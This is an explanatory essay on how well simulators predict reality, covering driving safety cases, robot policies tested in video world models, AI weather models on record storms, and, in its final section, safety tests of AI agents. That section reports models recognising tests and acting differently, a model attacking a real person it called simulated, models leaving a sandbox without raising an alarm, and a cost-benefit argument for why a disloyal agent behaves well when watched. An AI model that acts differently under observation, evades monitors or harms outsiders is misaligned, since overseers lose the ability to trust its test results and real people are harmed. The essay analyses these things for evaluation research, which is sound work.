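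UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed in June 2026 would also require them to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limitations. The European Commission proposed a related explanation in April. Assessors could run their own checks in simulation, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that these should stay within what the tools can handle.

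Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the rules, the manufacturer presents a safety case rather than a single number such as deaths per mile. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It can combine simulated miles, track tests and real driving, none of which would be enough alone. Much depends on the assessor, who has to judge whether the simulator was accurate enough for each claim.

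That judgement is hardest for learned simulators. Oefinger and colleagues report that existing credibility procedures assume a physics-based simulator, and that nobody has adapted them to video models. The UN rules may get more specific, since a guidance document was still under revision in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Robot policies inside a video model

Researchers can check a simulated robot test more easily than a simulated car crash, because they can repeat the task on the real robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this with more than 1,600 real trials.

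The simulator is a version of Veo 2, a general video model, that was trained further on recordings of robots. It receives the first image from each of four cameras and the movements planned by the robot's control policy, then generates what the cameras would see next. The policy responds to these images, and the process continues for eight seconds. People watched the videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

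The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Veo ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were too low, but they had a strong linear relationship with the real ones.

The researchers then tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object the robot had to handle, and they built matching scenes in reality. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these four kinds of change was 0.86, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line. With only four points, unrelated values would give a correlation at least this high about 7% of the time. Veo's mostly correct ranking of the changes by difficulty is better evidence, as are similar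 comparisons of five policies.

The team also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

Here the simulator is needed only to find possible dangers to test, since a real trial can show whether they exist. The report gives examples but no detection rate, so it's unclear how many dangers Veo missed. Veo's videos also contained errors, including an object that suddenly appeared while the gripper was handling something else.

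### Success-like predictions for failed actions

Veo underestimated success, but other robot models overestimate it. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether released world models could distinguish actions that complete a task from similar actions that fail.

CureWM, a method for training a world model, starts with successful demonstrations and changes the actions from a chosen moment, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. It makes each change at several strengths and runs the altered actions to find out which ones fail. The world model then trains on these failures, on altered attempts that still succeeded, and on its original data.

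One model predicts a value for each attempt, and the researchers counted any value above 0.5 as a predicted success. They tested it on 484 failed and 1,196 successful attempts at one group of simulated tasks in LIBERO.

| Model | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on official data | 80% | 69% |
| CureWM | 30% | 62% |

Before the repair, the model was more likely to predict success for a failed attempt than for a successful one. Four separately trained CureWM models rated 30% to 43% of failures as successes. In the version shown in the table, the repair raised the share of successes wrongly rated as failures from 31% to 38%.

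Testers need to measure both how often a model overrates failures and how often it rejects successes, because a model that predicts failure for everything will never overrate a failure. On LIBERO's longer tasks, the repaired model overrated only 2.5% of failures but rejected 99.4% of successes, so it had learned almost nothing about which attempts would work.

The choice of failures also mattered. Xu and colleagues trained with either 140 altered demonstrations that failed or 140 ordinary failures by a policy, keeping the successful examples and amount of training the same. The average gap between the values for successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. A likely reason is that an altered demonstration shares its beginning with a successful one, so the model has to learn which action made the difference. But the two sets also contained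 different kinds of failure, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that moved a cup. Given 30 action sequences that had failed, a video model trained further on successes alone predicted an ending closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure in 27 cases. With CureWM, this fell to 10. The samples are small, and the benefit didn't clearly carry over to picking up a cube.

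### Why ranking is easier than predicting failure

A simulator can rank policies correctly even if it misjudges many individual attempts. Let s be a policy's real success rate. Let a be the share of its successes that the simulator counts as successes, and b the share of its failures that the simulator wrongly counts as successes. The predicted success rate is

as + b(1 − s) = b + (a − b)s.

If a is larger than b and both are the same for every policy, the predicted rate increases linearly with the real one. With enough trials, the ranking is correct and the correlation is 1, even if the predicted rates are far from the real ones.

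For example, with CureWM's rates from the table (a = 0.62 and b = 0.30), policies that really succeed 90% and 50% of the time would have predicted success rates of 59% and 46%. The predictions rank the policies correctly, but they give the better one a failure rate of 41%, about four times its real rate of 10%. With the rates from before the repair, the predictions would be 70% and 74%, which would rank the worse policy higher. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether their repair improves the ranking of policies.

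Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 100,000 attempts. At CureWM's error rates, the simulator would detect 70 of these failures but also label about 38,000 successful attempts as failures. An assessor who saw only the simulated results couldn't tell whether the policy's real failure rate was one in a thousand or zero.

The formula also shows how a ranking can go wrong. If a simulator detects missed grasps but not dropped objects, b is higher for a policy that mostly drops things, and that policy will look better than it is. Training a policy in the simulator used to test it can have the same effect, because the policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. A fair test therefore needs real trials or at least a different simulator.

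### Whether video models reproduce how a policy fails

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven world models and in a reference environment, then compared the failures. The main tests used five policies on 20 tasks for a two-armed robot in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, with 50 attempts per policy on each task.

The best world model, DW05, had an average correlation of 0.597 between predicted and reference success rates. The other six ranged from −0.307 to 0.260. Chance differences between runs explain little of these low correlations, since running the reference simulator a second time gave a correlation of 0.942 with the first run.

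DW05 did much worse at showing where policies failed. The researchers divided each task into stages, such as grasping an object and putting it down, and compared how often each policy failed at each stage. DW05's correlation fell to 0.052, while the repeated reference runs reached 0.903. In one task, arranging blocks by size, a policy actually failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing it in 16%. A model called DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%, so an engineer who trusted it would have worked on placing the block rather than grasping it.

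The models also mixed up types of failure. Their estimates of how often a policy chose the wrong target or order, or failed to carry out the right plan, were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6 points between repeated reference runs.

These results are much weaker than Veo's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Veo wasn't among the seven models, and its main tests lasted only eight seconds and used scenes similar to its training data. Many WorldFailBench tasks have several stages, which gives errors more time to build up. Choromanski and colleagues also mainly compared success rates, so the strong correlation they found doesn't show whether Veo reproduces the right failures.

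The test most relevant to safety examined small changes that make a policy stop working. Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized an object in steps and chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose reference success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured the reference rates again with new random starts to make sure the differences weren't just due to lucky or unlucky runs.

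The world models understated the size of the change in 95.2% of 420 comparisons, so they tend to miss the sudden drops that a safety test should find. The researchers chose only pairs with large changes, and the result may not apply to smaller ones.

In one pair, the policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned from −60 to −80 degrees. Four of the seven models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

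## AI weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Every weather forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days, even when that weather is unlike anything on record, whereas nobody can stage 100 fatal crashes to check a driving simulator. Forecasting therefore directly tests how learned models perform in unprecedented conditions.

An AI weather model is a learned world model that takes no actions as inputs. It uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state a few hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step.

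### What the models learn from

Kieu (2026) explains in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* that direct observations are sparse over the open ocean, where hurricanes do much of their growing, and that satellites can't scan every storm in three dimensions. Because of these gaps, developers train AI weather models mostly on a reanalysis, a record of past weather that blends observations with a physics simulation. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

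In simplified form, the simulation predicts each value and a program then moves the prediction towards the measurement. Suppose the simulation puts the pressure at the centre of a storm at 975 hectopascals (hPa), an aircraft measures 945, and the program gives the measurement a weight of 0.4. The record then shows 975 − 0.4 × 30 = 963. Where there is no measurement, the record shows the simulation's prediction.

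A model that learns from this record inherits the strengths and errors of both sources. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes or typhoons). Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that two leading AI models do the same, even after their developers trained them further on newer ECMWF data. One of the two still predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025.

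AI weather models also depend on physics simulations every day, because each forecast starts from a blend of observations and simulation output. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, so will the AI models' training data, starting points and benchmarks.

### How good the forecasts are in 2026

Google DeepMind's hurricane model avoids much of the problem with weak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's forecasts. Three days ahead, its wind speeds were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model.

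The model is also better at predicting rapid intensification, in which winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. It scored about 0.5 on a measure that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events, while other leading models scored below 0.3.

According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, the model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the US National Hurricane Center, calls it by far the best-performing computer model forecasters have ever seen. KJZZ reports that in October it correctly predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted Louisiana.

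The model also helped forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the top of the scale, while the storm was still Category 1 (KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*). Melissa's pressure fell to 892 hPa in October 2025, among the lowest ever recorded in the Atlantic. But the training data contained many Category 5 storms, so this success doesn't show how the model would perform without them.

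### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model could predict storms stronger than any in its training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, which takes relatively little compute to train. They deleted from its training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, along with the moments just before. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and in ERA5 this threshold removes roughly Categories 3 to 5.

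Deleting the strong storms removed 25% of the training data. To check whether the smaller amount of data mattered, the researchers trained another version without a random 25%, keeping all the strong storms. They also trained one version without strong storms from the western Pacific, one without those from the North Atlantic, and one on all the data. They trained each of the five versions five times from different random starting parameters. Each of the 25 runs took about a week on four processors.

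The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours, which the team treated as Category 5. The version trained without strong storms forecast some strengthening on the first day, but its storms stopped deepening soon after they passed 988 hPa and barely got below 980. It underestimated the storms' intensity by about 10 hPa or more, enough to make a Category 5 storm look like a Category 3. When the forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

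For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the version trained on the full dataset reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa. The version trained with a random 25% of the data removed did about as well as the full one, so the absence of strong storms caused the failure, not the smaller dataset.

The failing version was as accurate as the others on global weather, storm tracks and weaker storms, so a forecaster who checked only these scores would not have known that it would fail.

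### Learning from storms elsewhere

The versions trained without strong storms from one ocean did much better there than the version trained without strong storms from anywhere. They predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm in that ocean and forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as the full version's.

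The reduced training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour and have winds that rise more sharply as the pressure falls.

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The maximum for that area in the AI weather models' training data was 33 millimetres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two of the models predicted over 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third predicted less than 33.

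The researchers suspected that the successful models had learned from similar storms in other places. They trained one of these models, GraphCast, further on data with the rain from such storms capped at 30 millimetres and Dubai's records unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well. This shows that training on storms elsewhere changes the forecast for Dubai. It's weaker evidence about how GraphCast first learned to make the forecast, because the extra training could have taught it a new limit.

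Sun and colleagues call this kind of learning translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker storms to stronger ones. Translocation doesn't remove every error. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres of rain for five storms that each had about 90 or more, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. This is partly because AI models tend to blur small, intense features, which can make them underestimate extremes.

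### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's main physics model with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, including newer versions of the first two. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each combination of grid point and time counts separately, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records.

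Most of the AI models were better on ordinary weather, but the physics model was more accurate on all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and the ones they predicted were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went beyond the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near it.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that these AI models and the physics model were forecasting different things. The AI models trained by minimising squared error. If Y is the uncertain temperature and a is the forecast, the expected squared error is

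E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²,

which is smallest when a is the average, E[Y]. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 36 °C and a 10% chance of 42 °C. The best forecast by this measure is 36.6 °C, so it won't predict a break of a 40 °C record even if the model has the probabilities exactly right. A single physics run shows one possible outcome and can reach 42. An average also falls further short as the outcome gets more extreme, so the growing errors don't prove that the AI models fail to extrapolate.

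Wessel and colleagues therefore used heat records from 2022 to compare ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. They included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The last column shows the squared error of the predicted probabilities of a record.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Reduction in probability error, three days ahead |
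|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 39–45% | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

Statistical correction brought the physics ensemble level with the AI models on missed records, but not on probabilities. The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational data 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles were no longer consistently better when checked against ERA5. They did better than the uncorrected physics ensemble when checked against 5,778 weather stations, although 50–52% of station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

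So AI models no longer trail physics models on record heat in general. But Wessel and colleagues say their result, which covers one year and one variable, doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation. A record for one place in May may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so the models may have succeeded through translocation. Their objection doesn't explain the cyclone result, because all versions of FourCastNet had the same training objective and differed only in their training data.

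### Why equations extrapolate

Above the air that the sea surface slows down, the wind circling a cyclone approximately satisfies

P = V²/r + fV,

where P is the inward force per kilogram from the pressure difference, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude. At 50 kilometres from the centre and 20 degrees latitude, winds of 20 metres per second require a force of 0.009 newtons per kilogram, and winds of 40 require 0.034.

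Suppose someone has records only between those speeds and draws a straight line through the end points. Within that range, the line is never more than about 11% off. At 80 metres per second, it gives 0.084, which is 36% below the equation's 0.132. The equation still works at 80 because it comes from Newton's laws, which don't depend on which storms people have recorded.

A weather simulator extrapolates only as well as its parts do. Some of those parts approximate processes too small for its grid, such as those inside clouds, and these approximations may fail in unusual conditions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the physics model also slightly underestimated heat and wind records.

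Adding one equation to an AI model's training may not be enough either. FourCastNet's forecasts violated the wind equation within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, and the full version violated it about as much as the version that failed on strong storms.

Zhang and colleagues suggest hybrid models, which keep the main physical equations and use neural networks for some of the approximations. Researchers could also train AI models on extreme events simulated with a physics model and rare-event sampling. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, slightly changed the starting conditions for a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, it turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could fill gaps in the training data, but they are still limited by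 the fidelity of the model that generates them.

### Holding back the extremes

Researchers could use the cyclone experiment's method elsewhere. They would choose a measure of severity, remove every case above a threshold from the training data, and test the model on cases above that threshold. They would have to train the model again from the start, because a finished model has already learned from the removed cases. They would also need a comparison model trained with the same amount of other data removed, and they should check whether similar extremes remain in the data under another label, such as storms from another ocean.

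A failure is strong evidence against relying on that training method beyond the record, while a success is weaker evidence for it. A model that could forecast Category 5 storms from Category 2 examples would have extrapolated across one gap, but a storm stronger than any on record might involve processes that matter little in weaker ones. With only 20 storms in the test, even a model that forecast all of them correctly could have a true failure rate as high as about 14% on similar storms, at 95% confidence.

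The test also works only for dangers that people have recorded and can rank by severity. A driving company could remove all recordings of hard braking, retrain its world model, and check the model's predictions against the removed recordings. Good predictions would be evidence that the model can predict braking harder than any it was trained on, but not that it can predict what happens when an elephant is on the road.

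## Testing the conduct of AI agents in simulated situations

Testing a forecast of a storm doesn't change the storm, but an AI agent built on a language model can sometimes recognise a test and act differently because of it. This makes it harder for developers to find out, before they release an agent, whether it will lie, break rules or sabotage its work when the stakes are real.

A behavioural safety test usually gives an AI agent a task with invented files, users and consequences, and records what the agent does. The test is a simulator, so any difference between the agent's conduct in the test and in real use is a sim-to-real gap.

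### How testers build a situation

Petri, an open-source testing tool, uses a second language model to run the simulation. This model receives a description of the scenario, plays the user, and makes up what the agent's tools return, such as the contents of a file the agent opens. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used an improved version of Petri to test four models. They work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The agent played a research assistant at an AI company, with tasks such as writing training data for a model or choosing a program to monitor it. In some versions, the model to be changed was the agent's own. Each task gave the agent chances to do poor work on purpose. The researchers found no sabotage,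 although two of the models often refused tasks.

Suppose an agent misbehaves at rate a when it believes it is in a test and at rate b when it doesn't. It holds this belief in a share r of test runs and a share s of real tasks. If nothing else differs, the misconduct rate in the test minus the rate in real use is

(r − s)(a − b).

With r = 0.9, s = 0.1, a = 1% and b = 5%, the test shows misconduct in 1.4% of runs, while the real rate is 4.6%. The test overstates misconduct if a is higher than b, for example because the agent breaks rules more readily when it thinks nobody real will suffer. The two rates are equal if the agent can't tell tests from real use (r = s) or if its belief makes no difference to its conduct (a = b).

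### How often models recognise tests

According to 张's summary of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure is not the r in the formula, because a model can consider that possibility without believing it. But it means that only about four in 100 runs show how the model acts without any suspicion. If none of those four contained misconduct, the true misconduct rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

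In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models recognize tests. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors. Some of the models' success reflects writing style, since about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real-use records depended on which model had produced the record.

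*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all of them, a weighted sum of internal signals also separated test prompts from real-use prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

Anthropic applied tools that read such signals to Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, the tools linked its recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't report how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without an estimate of a − b, readers can't tell from the 43% whether the model's real conduct would be better or worse than its conduct in tests. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that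 Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make it harder to predict real behaviour from test results.

### What recognition changes

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in a test with their conduct in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

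Success depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Since these runs could also have differed in other ways, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

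The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. As with the robot policies in Veo, the simulation was better at comparing models than at predicting their real success rates.

Other studies found different effects. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research. When the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from a model's reasoning, it took more covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. When they added such thoughts, it took fewer. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Knecht and colleagues, who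 found that a model's behaviour changes little when it states that it is in a test. A developer therefore can't correct for a model's recognition of tests by adding a standard amount to every test score.

### Real people taken for simulated ones

Models also make the opposite mistake. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

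Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the worst of AISI's cases, in which the model described a real person it was attacking as simulated. They replayed the situation with made-up tool results and gradually added information that the person was real. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Its bad arguments about the person all favoured the conclusion that allowed it to continue, which was that the person was simulated. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and advise testers to take misconduct seriously even if the model says its surroundings are fake.

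They then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or less. However, these newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said, correctly, that its tool results were fake.

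### Tests built from real work

Souly and colleagues tried to make tests indistinguishable from real use. They studied the requests that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, sends while it works, and rebuilt its tools in their simulation. They also took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise each one as a task, and ran those tasks in the simulation. Since the tasks were the same, a model could tell simulated records from real ones only by flaws in the simulated surroundings. Most models did no better than chance at picking the simulated record when shown it beside a real one, and the best was right 62% of the time.

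The sabotage scenarios still looked like tests because the tasks were suspicious. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that agents don't yet do in real use. But an agent that later meets such a task in real use may also suspect a test. In that case r and s are both high, and the test result still applies.

OpenAI takes anonymised real conversations and has a new model continue them. When a task involves tools, another language model simulates their results, using a saved copy of the files and the results from the original session. Contradictions in the simulated results can reveal to the model being tested that the situation isn't real, and more capable models notice them more easily. A test that convinced one model may therefore not convince its successor, so testers have to check its credibility again, as engineers do when they use a driving simulator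 under new conditions.

Training may also make models recognise tests more often, without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight during reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

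### Why matching results don't reveal aims

Even perfectly realistic tests can't always reveal an agent's aims. One agent may want to do what its users intend, while another has a different aim but behaves well whenever people might catch it. If both act identically in every situation tested, the results can't distinguish them.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. The odds that an agent is the loyal one, after the tests, are

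odds before × P(results if loyal) / P(results if disloyal).

If both agents are certain to pass, the fraction is 1, and even 10,000 passed tests leave the odds unchanged.

The disloyal agent doesn't have to be good at recognising tests. Suppose it gains G by misbehaving unnoticed and loses L if people catch it, which happens with probability p. Misbehaving pays only if (1 − p)G > pL, or

p < G/(G + L).

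If an agent would lose 99 times as much by being caught misbehaving as it would gain by getting away with it, it will behave well in any test where it sees even a 1% chance that testers are watching. Byrnes's prediction about agents that plan around their programmers is a version of this argument. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it.

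*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. AISI's hacking exercises provide a less artificial example, in which two models behaved alike for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ever tried to attack an outsider. But GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited the harm an attack would do or the fact that it was outside the task. If the obstacles disappeared, the two models might act very differently.

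By this argument, good results can't prove that an agent has good aims, but it doesn't follow that any particular agent has bad ones. The argument is strongest when a disloyal agent never makes a mistake. If a disloyal agent slipped in one test in 1,000, it would have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so passing them all would multiply the odds of loyalty by 2.7. Passing 5,000 would multiply them by about 150. A difference in aims would do no harm if two agents acted alike in every situation that ever arose, so the danger lies in important situations that nobody has tested.

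### Evidence from outside the test

Developers can give an agent real but limited work and extend its powers gradually. Real work has no sim-to-real gap, and developers can use the agent's failures to improve the tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after several incidents, built tests from them, and found that progress on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But each stage shows only how the agent acts with its current powers. An agent that weighs gains against the risk of detection could wait to misbehave until it has more to gain.

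Gradual release also depends on noticing misconduct. AISI tested whether models could leave a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 张 reports.

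Interpretability, the study of a network's internal signals, can add to the evidence from conduct, since two agents that act alike may differ inside. When Hua and colleagues adjusted the internal signals of their two-faced model, it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This let them observe b, the rate of misconduct when the model doesn't suspect a test, inside a test. But they had hidden the misconduct in the model themselves, so they already knew what it was. In an ordinary model, researchers can find a signal for "this is a test" much more easily than one for an aim, and changing the signal may also alter other behaviour.

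*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. One of them, Goodfire, will examine the models' internals, and another, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers. Their findings could distinguish between two agents with the same test scores.

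Developers can also limit the damage an agent could do, whatever its aims, by letting it act on real systems only where people can measure and undo the result. A programming agent can change real code if there is a backup, and a laboratory agent can mix a microlitre before anyone mixes a litre. Because the consequences are real, the agent has no simulation to recognise. Good conduct under these limits is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle irreversible actions, where an agent with a hidden aim may have the most to gain.

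Combining methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each miss a dangerous agent 20% of the time would all miss it only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, because an agent that understands how people supervise it could defeat several checks at once.

### Situations without human precedent

How much any of this helps in a situation no person has faced depends on what people can measure, and when.

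Sometimes people can measure the outcome in time. Nobody had tried most of GPT-5's protein recipes before, but researchers could measure the yield from the glow in each well within about a day. Engineers can likewise measure the results of an agent's unfamiliar way of routing internet traffic if they try it on a small part of the network and can switch back. People can judge such results without earlier experience, but they need to measure the possible harms as well as the benefit.

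In other cases people can measure the outcome only when it is too late. If a drug caused a disease after ten years and a million people started taking it each year, about ten million would have taken it before the first cases appeared. OpenAI says some failures of AI agents are likewise too rare to show up in routine use, or too serious to risk there. It uses other agents to search for these failures. They change the task and surroundings, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. Developers can then work on fixing any failure found, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, as with simulated driving. For dangers already on record, developers can also use the cyclone researchers' method of holding back the worst cases.

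The hardest situations are those where people don't know what to measure. Suppose an agent designs a new kind of financial market that slowly makes people worse off in a way no existing statistic records. A simulator wouldn't reveal the harm unless its designers had happened to include it, and the numbers from a real trial would look reassuring. The flipped brick was easy to recognize as a failure because everyone knew what a stacked brick should look like. Without such a standard, people can put off any step they couldn't reverse. They can also keep detailed records, so that they can look for a harm once someone thinks of it.
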